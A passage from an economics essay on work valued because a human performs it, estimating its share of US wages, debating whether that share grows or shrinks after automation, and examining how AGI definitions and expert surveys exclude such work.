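| Middle | The narrow count, childcare, therapy, and a tenth to a half of other selected jobs | About 2% to 7% of wages |
| Broad | Seven occupational groups, whole | 31% of jobs; 27% of wages |
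| Imas | Education, care, hospitality, therapy, local services | Nearly 50 million jobs; about 30% of jobs |

The two published figures differ partly because Trammell measures money and Imas counts people, which gives low-paid work more weight in Imas's figure. Trammell also divides by GDP, which includes profits and rents as well as wages. US GDP is about $30 trillion, so 0.6% of it is about $180 billion, or 1.7% of the wages in the employer survey. A definition of AGI that weights work by wages would need the 1.7% figure.

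Trammell's figure also covers an industry rather than a set of occupations, so it includes cleaners and cashiers at casinos, golf courses, gyms and theme parks as well as performers. The country has 397,830 amusement and recreation attendants, nearly twice the number of people in the whole narrow count. This explains how total wages in the sector can be about nine times those in the narrow count, even though the sector excludes the clergy. Trammell seems to regard the performers' part as tiny, since he writes in a comment on Imas's essay that people still spend "a share of ~0 on human performers".

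Imas doesn't list the occupations behind his 50 million, but his figure is so close to the broad count that he presumably includes whole sectors too. This accounts for most of the difference between the two economists' estimates. If *f* is a quarter, the middle count is about 4% of wages. Counting the same doctors, nurses, aides, teachers and servers whole raises it to 13%, with no change in what patients or diners want. Adding everyone else in the seven groups, from cooks to laboratory workers, brings it to 27%.

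Imas's figure is a poor estimate of how much work machines could never take over, because he expects them to take over most of the doctor's tasks. He could reply that he was describing the sectors where people will work in future, and that a job survives if a human is worth having for any important part of it, which is a reasonable way to think about employment.

### What official statistics leave out

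None of these counts measures human-provenance work directly, because official statistics record what workers do and earn, not why customers pay for their work. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *May 2025 Occupation Profiles* sort the whole economy by occupation, and the entry for musicians and singers covers both soloists whom people travel to hear and little-known session players, whom a machine might replace without listeners minding.

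Handicraft has the opposite problem. Only 4,580 employees are counted as craft artists, but some of the country's 22,440 jewelers also make things by hand for people who value that, as do some tailors, bakers and cabinetmakers. Others in these jobs run machines or do repairs, and the official figures don't separate the two groups. The craft part of the narrow count may therefore be too high or too low, though its small size suggests it is too low.

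Tips are weak evidence that customers prefer a human worker, because Americans tip so routinely, though they often do so for friendly service rather than for the food. The employer survey also doesn't separate tips from other wages.

In August 2026 the Bureau announced new categories for comparing occupations by their theoretical and observed exposure to AI. These could help with finding out what machines can do, which is the other half of the problem. They won't show whether a patient would pay more for a human who did the same thing equally well. Someone would have to test that task by task, with a study like the one Imas proposed, and use the results in place of *f*.

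### What inclusion does to a threshold

Even rough counts are enough to work out when the treatment of this work affects whether a system qualifies as AGI. Let *h* be human-provenance work as a share of the denominator, and suppose machines cover none of it. If they cover a share *c* of everything else, their total coverage is *c* × (1 − *h*). To reach a threshold *T*, they therefore need:

*c* = *T* ÷ (1 − *h*)

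Suppose the economy's work is worth $100, of which $10 is human-provenance work. If a definition of AGI requires machines to be able to do half of the total, they must be able to do $50 of the remaining $90, or 55.6%. If the definition left out human-provenance work, they would need to do only half of the $90, or $45.

The table shows how much of the other work machines must cover for various values of *h* and *T*.

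| Human-provenance share | Threshold 50% | Threshold 90% | Threshold 99% | Threshold 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% (narrow count) | 50.1% | 90.2% | 99.2% | Impossible |
| 1% | 50.5% | 90.9% | 100% | Impossible |
| 4% (middle count, *f* = a quarter) | 52.1% | 93.8% | Impossible | Impossible |
| 10% | 55.6% | 100% | Impossible | Impossible |
| 30% (roughly the broad count) | 71.4% | Impossible | Impossible | Impossible |

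Machines cannot meet a threshold *T* if *h* is greater than 1 − *T*, because too little other work is left. For example, they cannot meet a 99% threshold if human-provenance work makes up more than 1% of the total, however capable they are.

On the narrow count, whether to include this work hardly matters for a definition that requires "most" work, such as OpenAI's. Including it would mean that machines had to cover 50.1% of other work instead of 50%, and nobody can measure coverage that precisely. But for a definition that requires all work, the choice determines whether machines can ever meet it. If fans insisted on watching even one human professional footballer, machines could never reach 100%, even if they could do all other work. Trammell makes a similar point about surveys in which AI researchers give "full automation of labor" a median date soon after 2100. He thinks one should question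 this forecast, or perhaps rule it out from first principles, because some goods need a human by their nature.

Thresholds between these extremes are more sensitive to how one counts. The forecasters' threshold, for example, is more than 90% of the economic roles of 2025. If human-provenance work is 4% of the total, machines can qualify by covering 93.8% of the rest, which is harder than 90% but possible. If one counts all the work of the middle group's doctors, nurses, aides, teachers and servers as human-provenance work, the share rises to 13%, and no machine can qualify because less than 90% of the total remains.

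Only the broad count makes much difference to a "most" threshold. If the broad group made up 30% of all work and machines could do none of it, they would have to do more than 70% of other work, instead of half, which could plausibly delay the date by years. But machines would surely be able to do some of the work in schools, hospitals and restaurants, such as washing dishes and running blood tests. If they could do a third of the broad group's work, that would be 10% of the total, and they would need another 40%, or 57.1% of the remaining work, to reach half. If they could do two thirds of it, they would need only 42.9% of the rest.

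For a definition that requires "most" work, then, human-provenance work is unlikely to decide the result at today's weights.

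## How large its share could become after automation

Work valued because a human performs it is a few percent of the economy today, but that share could change once machines do most other work. It could grow to a third or more if people spend the savings from automation on such work, or shrink to almost nothing if they spend them on new machine-made goods. Economists have serious arguments for both outcomes.

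### When everything else gets cheaper

In the 1960s the economists William Baumol and William Bowen pointed out that a string quartet takes as many players and as many minutes to perform as it did when the composer wrote it. Factories make far more per worker than they used to, so they can pay higher wages. Orchestras have to raise pay too, to keep their musicians from leaving for other work, which makes concerts increasingly expensive relative to manufactured goods. Economists call this the Baumol effect. Human-provenance work should be especially prone to it, because replacing the human would remove part of what customers pay for.

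Whether a higher price leads to more spending depends on the elasticity of substitution, written σ, which measures how readily buyers switch to other things. If the relative price of human work rises r-fold, people pay r times as much for each unit and buy r^(−σ) times as many units, both relative to everything else. For each dollar they spend on other things, their spending on human work therefore changes by a factor of

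r × r^(−σ) = r^(1−σ)

For example, people might spend $5 on human-provenance work for every $95 on other things. If its relative price then rises 100-fold, the result depends heavily on σ:

| σ | Human work bought, relative to other goods | Spending on human work per $95 on other goods | Share of all spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | A tenth as much | $50 | 34% |
| 1 | A hundredth as much | $5 | 5% |
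| 1.5 | A thousandth as much | $0.50 | 0.5% |

With σ at 1, these people could go to as many concerts as before while buying a hundred times as much of everything else.

Nobody knows what σ is for human-provenance work, and it may not be low even if people are strongly attached to human performers. A football fan who would never watch robots play might still switch from a season ticket to films and video games if the ticket's price rose far enough. σ is also unlikely to stay constant over a hundredfold price rise, since people may accept the first doubling of a ticket price but stop buying after the fifth.

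### When people get richer

Cheap machine-made goods also leave people with more money, and richer people divide their spending differently. Income elasticity is the percentage by which spending on something rises when income rises by 1%. If it were 1.5 for human-provenance work, a tenfold rise in income would multiply spending on that work by 10^1.5, or about 32, and a budget share that started at 5% would rise to about 16%. The elasticity would have to fall eventually, because no share can exceed 100%.

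Imas considers this income effect more important than the Baumol effect. He expects the relational sector would grow even if automation advanced equally fast everywhere, because people can eat only so much, while the wish to have what others lack is hard to satisfy. His experiments with art prints link human origin to exclusivity, but they don't show that people care more about exclusivity as they get richer.

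He relies on economic history for that. Diego Comin, Danial Lashkari and Martí Mestieri studied structural change, the movement of spending and work from farming to manufacturing and then to services. Imas reports that they found income effects account for over 75% of the pattern and price effects for about a quarter. But services include banking and phone contracts as well as nurseries and restaurants. The result is good evidence that richer societies want more services, but weaker evidence that they want humans to provide them, since only humans could do so for most of this history.

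Household budgets raise the same difficulty. Imas reports that in the 2022 US Consumer Expenditure Survey, the top fifth of households by income spent 4.3 times as much in total as the bottom fifth, and the gap was much wider for dining out, entertainment and education. But a family that pays for a famous university may want its professors, its degree or its other students.

The economist Joachim Hubmer looked more directly at labor, including labor at earlier stages of a product's supply chain. According to Trammell's Forethought essay, he found that at any given time, richer US households spend a larger fraction of their budgets on goods whose supply chains pay a large share to workers. But he also found that as the country got richer, the labor share, meaning the fraction of national income paid to workers rather than to owners of capital, fell. Hubmer attributes this to people continually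 finding new uses for capital, which in recent decades outweighed the taste for labor-intensive goods.

Both sides cite Hubmer. Imas takes from him that growth pushes spending towards labor, even if technology pushes it the other way, while Trammell concludes that technology has had the larger effect. Neither reading is specifically about human-provenance work, because customers may be willing to buy a labor-intensive product from a machine. Hand-picked strawberries, for example, take a lot of labor, but few shoppers care who picked them.

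Economists also disagree about how far the labor share has fallen. The Noahpinion newsletter *roundup 86 unintended consequences* describes a steady fall in the US since the turn of the century but raises the question of how much of it comes from measurement. Imas told Patel about a paper by Atkinson in which the labor share does not fall if the accounting method is kept constant.

### A world with plenty of everything else

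Although Trammell expects the labor share to approach zero, he offers one of the clearest models of how it could approach 100%. Economists use "utility" for a score of how well off someone is. In his model, a person's utility depends on K, the quantity of machine-made goods they have, and L, the quantity of human labor they enjoy:

utility = 10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

Machine-made goods can contribute at most 10 points, because e^(−K) shrinks towards zero as K grows, and human work can contribute at most 1. People in this model have a mild taste for human performers and carers, and could live quite well without any.

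Machines can multiply, but there is only about one worker per person, so L stays at 1. In a competitive market, prices are proportional to what one more unit would add to utility, which is 10e^(−K) for machine-made goods and e^(−L) for human work. Multiplying each by the quantity gives relative spending:

| K | Machine-made goods: K × 10e^(−K) | Human work: 1 × e^(−1) | Share spent on human work |
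|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.68 | 0.37 | 9% |
| 5 | 0.34 | 0.37 | 52% |
| 10 | 0.005 | 0.37 | 99% |

At K = 10, people have ten times as many machine-made goods as at K = 1, but an additional one is worth so little to them that the price has collapsed. Human work receives 99% of spending, although it still provides only about 6% of utility. Its share of spending is high because human work is scarce, much as diamonds cost more than water.

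Human work is also a luxury in this model. In Forethought's example, K is 5 and nearly everyone has a budget of 1. Anyone with a budget below 0.38 buys only machine-made goods. Above that, the share spent on human work rises with the budget, towards about five sixths for the very rich. The same formula therefore produces both the price effect and the income effect.

Trammell thinks standard models of economic growth underrate this possibility because they usually assume a single kind of output, which people can either consume or turn into new capital at a fixed rate. Under that assumption, labor keeps its share only if it remains essential for making everything, including machines. But robots could build more robots without human help while people still wanted human nurses and musicians. He notes that capital goods have become cheaper relative to consumer goods in recent decades.

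### New things to buy

The 99% depends on people having more and more of the same machine-made goods. Inventors keep adding new ones, and Trammell represents this with a number N that rises as they do:

utility = N(1 − e^(−K/N)) + (1 − e^(−L))

N is the most that machine-made goods can contribute to utility. With a higher N, people also tire of these goods more slowly. Spending on them is now proportional to K × e^(−K/N), and spending on human work is still 0.37.

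| K | N | Machine-made goods | Share spent on human work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 3.68 | 9% |
| 100 | 10 | 0.005 | 99% |
| 100 | 30 | 3.57 | 9% |
| 100 | 100 | 36.8 | 1% |

Without invention, a tenfold increase in machine-made goods raises the share of human work from 9% to 99%. If N also rises tenfold, the share falls to 1%. In the row where N is 30, N has only tripled, yet the share stays at 9%. If K rose another tenfold, to 1,000, N would have to rise about sixfold to hold the share there, so invention would have to come closer to keeping pace with production. The exact numbers depend on the formula, but they show that the forecast depends on how fast invention grows relative to production, and nobody has measured either rate for an economy run by machines.

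Trammell gives the example of Mongolia in the year 1000. A local economist might have predicted that people would eventually have enough horses, cheese and yurts, while a song would always take a singer just as long, so singers would one day earn nearly all the money. A thousand years later, people spend almost nothing on singers and instead buy things like cars and smartphones, which no number of horses could replace.

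Trammell sees the same pattern in soft drinks. Coca-Cola can limit the supply of its original drink to whatever earns the most, so it is in a stronger position than workers who cannot all act together. Yet its share of US soda sales has fallen from over 50% in 1940 to under 20% today, because other companies kept inventing drinks. Trammell grants that human identity might protect a product better than a brand does. He thinks it is conceivable that even a quintillion dollars of research would produce nothing people preferred to watching Lionel Messi or the chess champion Magnus Carlsen.

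In *You are not a horse*, a reply to this essay, the economist Albrecht (2026) takes its argument seriously but points out that new work for humans has also emerged in the past. In 1929 most US consumer spending went on physical goods, and today about two thirds goes on services, where workers receive a larger share of the value. Horses had no such sector to move into when tractors arrived.

A weakness of the Mongolian example is that it lets machine-made goods expand from horses to smartphones but counts only singing as human work. Medieval Mongolia had no speech therapists, yoga teachers or driving instructors either. If some of their work is valued because a human performs it, the share of such work may have grown considerably even though the singers' share stayed near zero.

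But the new jobs appeared while machines could not do them. Driving instructors have work because learners need someone to teach them, and many learners might prefer to learn without a stranger in the car. Past growth in services would support Albrecht's case much more strongly if machines had already been able to teach, treat and serve people equally well.

### Competition for money and time

Other things besides human work will stay scarce. The Forethought essay lists natural beaches, historical artifacts, cleared flight paths for private jets and inventions still under patent. If everyone becomes rich and the number of unspoilt beaches stays the same, beaches could take a growing share of spending for the same reason concerts could.

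Other goods keep their value because people use them against each other. Two companies in a lawsuit might each spend $1 million on lawyers. If AI makes legal work ten times cheaper, each side may buy ten times as much of it, leaving both with the same bill and the same chance of winning as before. Trammell considers this the natural central case for such contests, which also include marketing and cybersecurity. In that case, the share of spending that goes to these contests stays constant, which prevents human work's share from approaching 100% but does not push it towards zero.

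If the larger robot army almost always wins, a government gains as much from the last robot as from the first, and military spending can take an ever larger share of the economy. Spending on lawsuits may level off, since extra legal work is useless once both sides have found all the evidence.

Many human services also use up the customer's time. A free film can be too expensive for someone with something better to do, and Trammell expects machine-made entertainment to become very good indeed. He uses another formula for this, in which L is the fraction of a person's time spent with a human-provenance good:

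utility = (1 − L) × N(1 − e^(−K)) + L

Spending all of one's time on human company is worth 1, and spending all of it on machine-made experiences is worth N(1 − e^(−K)). If N is 1.5 and K is 1, the machine-made option is worth 0.95, and people spend all their time on human company. If K rises to 2, the machine-made option is worth 1.30, and people no longer want human company even if it is free.

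This sudden switch comes from the formula's assumption that the tenth hour of anything is as enjoyable as the first. But people get tired of doing one thing, so they would probably keep some time for each other even if an average hour with a machine were more fun. The argument still matters for concerts and restaurants, which compete directly for an evening.

It works less well for care. If dressing a wound takes ten minutes, the patient spends that time whether a human or a machine does it, so choosing a human nurse takes no extra time. A machine could still reduce demand for nurses by healing the wound faster or preventing the injury.

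### The exchange between Imas and Trammell

Imas says in his essay that his question differs from Trammell's. Trammell asks whether the labor share stays high in the very long run, while Imas asks which sectors of a rich country will gain spending and jobs as commodities become cheap. He accepts that the labor share may fall and claims only that it will remain substantial.

Trammell objected in a comment that, if this was the difference, his own analysis was the one relevant to the labor share. He argued that advanced AI would make existing goods cheaper and people richer, but would also create new goods, which Imas's formal model left out. Imas later conceded that he had overstated the difference between their questions. Both accept that new goods will appear but disagree about whether these will outweigh the shift towards human work.

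Imas thinks that what billionaires buy today, such as handmade clothes and hand-prepared food, offers a clue to the future. Trammell replied that nobody could have predicted how a modern American on $40,000 a year would spend by studying someone in medieval England with 40 times the average income. The rich of any period can choose only among the goods that exist, and they may favour human work because nobody has yet invented machine-made goods they would like better.

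Imas answered that the comparison was unfair because the medieval rich had no cheap factory-made shirts to turn down, while today's rich do and still choose handmade ones. This is a good reason to think that ordinary mass production doesn't destroy the taste for human work. It doesn't answer Trammell's objection, though, because handmade shirts haven't yet had to compete with whatever AI might invent in 2060.

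Imas makes a stronger objection when he says that Trammell keeps returning to performers and neglects care, teaching and hospitality. Trammell acknowledged that if medicine and coffee are partly relational, the share of relational goods may have risen a lot over time and could keep rising. Much of the dispute therefore depends on how many patients and café customers would pay extra for a human to do the work.

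By the time Imas and Trammell talked to Patel in June 2026, their views were closer than their essays suggest. Imas agreed that the labor share would go to zero if new machine-made goods appeared fast enough and nothing similar happened in the human sector. Trammell's central prediction was that work like singing would have a negligible share, but he said that it could go either way.

### Buying status

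Another argument for lasting human work is based on status. If everyone owned a machine that could make any object for free, expensive shoes would no longer impress anyone, because anyone could have the same pair. But each person would still have only 24 hours in a day, so having other people cook, sew or sing for you would remain a sign of rank. The cooks and singers would want something in return that their own machines could not make, such as other people's time. A singer who wants a haircut won't always find a barber who wants a song, so they might still use money to trade.

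The wish for status is also hard to satisfy. Veblen observed in 1899 that no general rise in wealth could satisfy a desire to have more than others. If everybody buys twice as many hours of human service, nobody gains status. The economist Fred Hirsch later argued that as growth makes ordinary goods plentiful, people compete harder for "positional" goods, which cannot become plentiful.

The argument is weakest in assuming that human time would be the only thing left to compete for. A house on a particular cliff or a painting by Van Gogh would remain scarce whatever machines could make. If people cared only about rank, they could spend all their money on such houses and paintings and none on singers.

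In the Forethought essay, Trammell raises the more unusual objection that rich people can also win status by owning things that make money, such as sports teams, newspapers and rocket companies, or by having the largest fortune. Those who compete this way will end up richer than those who spend their money on servants and singers, so their tastes will have a growing influence on total spending.

Compound interest can shrink the share of income spent on human services, even if some people spend all their income on them. Suppose two families each have $1 billion and earn 5% a year. One spends its whole income on human services, so its fortune stays the same. The other reinvests everything. At the start, half of their combined income goes on human services. After 100 years, the second family has about $131 billion, and less than 1% of the combined income goes on human services. In the past,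 even the second family's investments would have employed builders and engineers, but once robots can build robots, those investments can be made without employing anyone.

Imas gave Patel two reasons for doubt. The first was that if most people have all the machine-made goods they want, investing in more machines will pay less, and the rich will have more reason to spend. The second was that great industrialists have usually wanted admiration, which led many of them to build libraries. Trammell thought that some people do want to accumulate wealth without limit, and that they have not taken over the economy only because their heirs squandered the money or their foundations spent it. Longer lives or better-run trusts could allow these fortunes to keep growing, while a heavy inheritance tax would make that harder. The forecast therefore depends as much on law and politics as on how much people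 value work done by humans.

### Work that growth does not depend on

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, reaches Trammell's conclusion by a different argument. He classifies work by what happens if the amount of it stays fixed while the rest of the economy grows. Work is a bottleneck if growth must eventually stop unless the work's price rises forever. Producing energy and advancing science are probably bottlenecks. Work is supplementary if growth can continue without that price rise, and he suggests arts and crafts, hospitality and live performance as likely examples.

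Restrepo assumes that AGI can do any work given enough computing power, and that computing power keeps growing without limit. Under these assumptions, machines eventually do all the bottleneck work, because there are too few people for a growing economy to depend on. Humans may keep some supplementary work, since computing power is more useful elsewhere. A hotel might keep its human receptionist even though a machine could replace her, only because the computing power needed would earn more in a fusion laboratory.

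Her pay has a ceiling, however. If she earned more than the compute needed to do her job would cost, the hotel would replace her. In the simplest case, where machines can be found at work on every kind of task, total output becomes

output = A × (compute + the compute needed to replicate all human work)

where A is the output from one unit of compute. Suppose it takes 60 units to replicate all human work. If the economy has 40 units of its own, workers earn 60% of total income. If it has 5,940, they earn 1%, although each unit of their work still earns A. Restrepo concludes that the labor share goes to zero.

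He anticipates the objection that no machine can supply the human touch, and answers that enough compute would make up for it. He asks whether a patient would still insist on a human therapist if a machine matched the best therapists, knew the patient perfectly and was available at any hour. On his view, a customer's preference for humans only increases the compute needed to win them over.

Restrepo's assumption is plausible for many buyers, but it rules out products that by definition include a human. No amount of compute can replace the runners in a human sprint championship, so the cost of replacing them doesn't cap their pay. If fans became rich enough and cared enough, their pay could rise along with everyone's income.

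The model also has the single kind of output that Trammell warns about. Whether work valued because a human performs it is supplementary depends on the preferences in dispute. In Trammell's first example, where nobody invents anything, the price of human work relative to machine-made goods rises without limit, so human work behaves more like a bottleneck. With enough new goods, it behaves like Restrepo's supplementary work. Restrepo says the boundary between the two will depend on future preferences and on what alternatives people have.

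### Spending, the labor share and wages

Forecasts about this work are easy to misread because they concern three different quantities: the share of spending that goes on human-provenance work, the labor share, and the level of wages. These can move in different directions, as in the following invented economy:

| | Before automation | After automation |
|---|---|---|
| Total income and spending | $100 | $1,000 |
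| Spending on human-provenance work | $5 | $300 |
| Its share of spending | 5% | 30% |
| All wages | $60 | $150 |
| Labor share | 60% | 15% |

After automation, human-provenance work is the only paid work left. Half of the $300 goes to the people who do it and half to the owners of the halls, clinics and equipment they use. The share of spending on human-provenance work is six times as high as before, the labor share is a quarter of what it was, and total wages are two and a half times as high. Someone could accurately call this a boom in human work, a collapse in labor's position or a large pay rise. Because human-provenance work now earns all wages, a denominator that weighted work by current wages would contain nothing else.

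Albrecht similarly calculates that if 85% of spending goes to things with no human labor in them, and labor makes up at least 30% of the value of the remaining 15%, the labor share is at least 4.5% (0.15 × 0.30). This result depends entirely on the two percentages he chose, though he calls it the lowest possible bound. It also does little to refute Trammell, who says a labor share stuck below 5% would have much the same implications for inequality as one that fell to zero.

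*Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (Albrecht, 2026) persuasively distinguishes a falling labor share from a vanishing one. The share reaches zero only if machines can replace people perfectly in everything or if capital keeps growing forever. The first condition fails wherever buyers insist on a human. The second requires new machines to remain profitable however many already exist. If AI hardware loses 30% of its value each year, largely because better hardware makes it obsolete, and savers want a 3% return for waiting, each new machine must bring in 33% of its cost a year, indefinitely. The labor share could fall from 60% to 20% without either condition being met.

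Wages could rise even if the share vanished. Restrepo argues that workers as a group must earn at least as much after AGI as before it, because they could always set up a zone without AGI and produce what they used to. The argument requires labor and compute to be the only scarce resources. If demand from machines raised the price of land and energy, people in the zone might not be able to afford the farms and fuel they once relied on. Trammell's essay takes no position on wages and allows that they could fall to zero.

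A total or an average can also fail to show who earns the money. Trammell notes that a few top entertainers could keep the labor share from falling while almost everyone else's wages became a tiny part of the economy. Higher pay may also buy many machine-made goods without buying more human attention. If most people earn their living by selling their time to each other, an hour's average wage will still buy about an hour of an average person's time, or less if an employer, such as a café owner, takes a share.

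### Data that would narrow the range

Imas told Patel that economists don't know even basic demand elasticities and need a "Manhattan Project for data". The conjoint study he proposed would help establish how many jobs contain any human-provenance work. To estimate σ, researchers would also have to vary the price difference over a wide range. An online clinic could offer equally accurate human and machine consultations and randomly vary the price of the human ones. If a 10% rise in the relative price cut relative demand by less than 10%, σ would be below 1 and the Baumol effect would raise the share of spending on human work. Price differences of tenfold or more would be much more informative than small discounts, because the forecasts concern very large changes.

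Lottery winners could help researchers separate the effect of income on spending from the effect of new inventions, because winners become richer overnight while the goods on sale stay the same. Comparing rich and poor households is less reliable, because they also differ in education, age and much else. A study of winners would need to record which services they would still buy from a human if an equally good machine were available. Otherwise, it would mistake spending on expensive medical treatment for a preference for human doctors.

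New goods are harder to study, but researchers could give randomly chosen households early access to new AI entertainment, tutors or companions and track their spending and time for a few years. Trammell's argument would gain support if those households went to fewer concerts and cancelled their human tutors, while Imas's would gain support if they saved money on software and spent it on restaurants and yoga classes.

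The market for computing gives some hints about whether people are running out of uses for machines. Patel described work by the economist Chad Jones showing that computing's share of the economy has been falling even though the number of transistors has grown enormously. Trammell summed up the trend by saying that the value of computation halves every 18 months. That looks like the satiation in his first model. More recently, though, Patel said that an H100, a chip used to run AI, cost more to rent than it had three years earlier, despite the release of better chips. If total spending on compute keeps rising as a share of income while supply grows, people are finding new uses for machines quickly, as Trammell expects. But a chip shortage could also raise rents for a few years, so the trend over a decade would be more informative than any one year's price.

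An important product with no paid human work anywhere in its supply chain would show that the economy had entered a new stage. According to Trammell, nothing has yet been automated this completely. Even for computers and electronic products in the US, only about half of the value goes to capital once one counts the labor at every earlier stage. Until such a product exists, falling prices and rising incomes will keep creating ordinary jobs along with any work valued because a human performs it, and we won't be able to tell the two apart from employment figures alone.

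## The argument for leaving it out of AGI definitions

The organizers of some of the best-known forecasts of advanced AI tell forecasters to ignore human-provenance work, so the forecasts avoid the question of how much of it there is. The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers since 2016 about two milestones. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labor (FAOL) arrives when machines could do the same for every occupation.

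*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, gives the 2023 survey's definitions of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL). Both contain an exclusion clause. The HLMI version reads "Ignore aspects of tasks for which being a human is intrinsically advantageous" and gives the example of being accepted as a jury member. The FAOL version is the same except that it refers to occupations instead of tasks. Both definitions end with "Think feasibility, not adoption."

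GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence* describes a 2018 survey in which AI policy researchers asked 2,000 American adults a similar question. The survey's definition required machines to do "almost all tasks that are economically relevant today" better than today's median human, but excluded tasks "legally or culturally restricted to humans, such as serving on a jury".

### Two ways to exclude a juror

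Both clauses use the example of a juror, but AI Impacts excludes only one aspect of the juror's task, being accepted as a juror. A machine would still have to weigh evidence better than jurors do. GovAI excludes the whole task, so a machine that could not understand a trial could still meet the definition.

The difference matters most when machines are bad at the work. Suppose that robots play the violin badly in the earlier economy of bookkeepers, truck drivers and concert soloists. The AI Impacts clause ignores the audience's preference for a human, but not the quality of the playing, so the soloists' $10 million stays in the total and coverage is 90%. If solo recitals count as culturally restricted to humans, GovAI's clause removes the soloists and coverage rises to 100%, even though no machine can play the concerto well.

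The clauses also cover different reasons for wanting a human. If a café customer would pay a little more for a human barista, the barista has an advantage, but the job isn't restricted to humans, so AI Impacts' clause would cover this preference and GovAI's would not. If only a human may legally drive a bus, GovAI's clause excludes the driving, even though a survey about machines should ask about exactly that kind of ability. AI Impacts' clause keeps it in, because a licensing rule is hardly an intrinsic advantage and respondents are supposed to think about feasibility.

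Juries are an odd example for either clause, since jury service is barely paid and no customer buys it. Respondents had to decide for themselves whether the clause also applied to priests, footballers or nurses.

Even specialists have overlooked these clauses. Sarma and colleagues describe FAOL as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, a reading that "feasibility, not adoption" was meant to prevent. AI Impacts' own summary of its results, *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), includes the clause under HLMI but omits it under FAOL.

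In his Forethought essay, Trammell suggests that one might rule out full automation from first principles because concerts need human performers, but he also overlooks the clause. A researcher could agree with him about concerts and still give a date for FAOL, because the clause says to disregard the fact that the performers are human. His point does hold against using that date to predict what workers will earn, as he says he and Patel did in an earlier essay, because human performers would still be earning wages when machines met the survey's definition.

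### Definitions without a clause

Other recent definitions have no such clause. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in "every primarily non-physical occupation". The system must do so on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, judged by human performance in 2025, and cost at most five times as much as the equivalent human labor.

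The clergy plausibly count as a mainly non-physical occupation, since they preach, teach, counsel and run parishes. Suppose a priest has 20 non-physical tasks and the church reserves two of them, such as absolving penitents, for ordained humans. A machine could still pass by doing the other 18, which is exactly the 90% required. If the church reserved a third task, no machine could qualify as AGI, however well it did all other work. Clergy hold only about one in 2,700 jobs in the US employer survey, but a machine has to pass in every occupation, however small.

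The forecasters evidently did not read the definition this way. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed, and 2050 as the median year if that happened. They may have judged priests by the quality of their advice and sermons, or not thought about priests at all. A footnote in the same publication paraphrases the definition as beating top human performance on "the vast majority" of non-physical work tasks. Under that wording, there would be far too few clergy to matter.

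Open Philanthropy's *AI Worldviews Contest* (2023), which offered prizes for essays about AGI, similarly allowed for exceptions. It defined AGI as AI that could quickly and affordably learn to perform "nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks" at about human cost or less. The word "nearly" can exclude work valued because a human performs it, without an explicit clause, as long as such work is a small part of the total.

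### The gap between tasks and occupations

Forecasts for HLMI and FAOL are decades apart. If the exclusion clauses worked as intended, the two should arrive at about the same time, because machines that could do every task should be able to do every occupation. The table shows the year by which each survey's combined forecast gives a 50% chance of each.

| Survey | HLMI | FAOL | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
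| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The first three rows come from Grace and colleagues. The last comes from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report on the survey that AI Impacts published in September 2026. The survey's 1,580 respondents answered in December 2024, about 21 months before publication. The survey probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, because they now publish less at the conferences from which AI Impacts draws its sample.

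Grace and colleagues write that they "do not know what accounts for this gap". It may be a framing effect, in which people answer the same question differently depending on its wording. They also point to two differences in the questionnaire. Only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. Before giving a date for FAOL, respondents had to predict the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then name an existing occupation that they expected to be among the last automated. Portfolio reports that the researchers who ran the latest survey were still unsure of the cause.

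Human-provenance work should not explain the gap, because both questions exclude it in the same way. But being asked to name one of the last jobs to be automated may have made some people think of priests or athletes and forget the exclusion. Anyone who counted footballers, and expected there would always be human ones, would have given a very late date or none.

Some of the answers fit this explanation. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, found that opinion about FAOL was extremely polarised. For 2080 and 2100, one large group put the chance near zero and another put it near certainty, while answers about HLMI showed no such split. Among respondents asked when FAOL would reach a 50% chance, the median answer was 70 years, but the mean was about 784,000 years because a few people gave enormous numbers, by which they may have meant "never". However,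 a belief that robots will never match human hands would produce the same pattern, and some answers about HLMI were enormous too.

The occupations that respondents named could help to settle this. AI Impacts has put the anonymized responses online. If they include those occupations, someone could compare the FAOL dates of people who named priests, athletes or judges with the dates of people who named plumbers or surgeons. Much later dates in the first group would suggest that the clause had failed. A cleaner test would be to remove the clause from half of the next questionnaires, chosen at random. Similar dates in both halves would show that the clause had little effect on how people answered.

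The cause of the difference matters for anyone who wants a single date. Adamczewski treats the two questions as framings of one question and, using a different way of averaging, combines the answers into a 50% date of 2073. This is reasonable if the difference is only framing. If one group was counting footballers and the other was not, the combined date is not an answer to either question. In practice, people mostly hear the earlier date, which is the one for HLMI. Of the 20 articles he looked at that cited the survey, six gave only the HLMI date, one gave both dates, and the rest gave neither.

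### The argument in four steps

The case for an exclusion clause can be put like this:

1. Definitions of AGI describe what machines can do.
2. In human-provenance work, buyers would turn down a machine at the same price even if it were just as capable as the human.
3. Their refusal therefore says nothing about what the machine can do.
4. So a definition of AGI should leave this work out of the count.

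Chess is the argument's best example. Machines are not missing any chess skill, so it would be wrong to treat the prize money for the human world title as payment for work that they cannot yet do.

Changes in taste also support the argument. Susskind imagines that people might one day value a piece of music because a machine composed it, out of awe at a system that could draw on all of human experience at once. If the machine's coverage rose as a result, the increase would reflect listeners' tastes, since the machine would be no more capable than before.

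### Definitions that measure change

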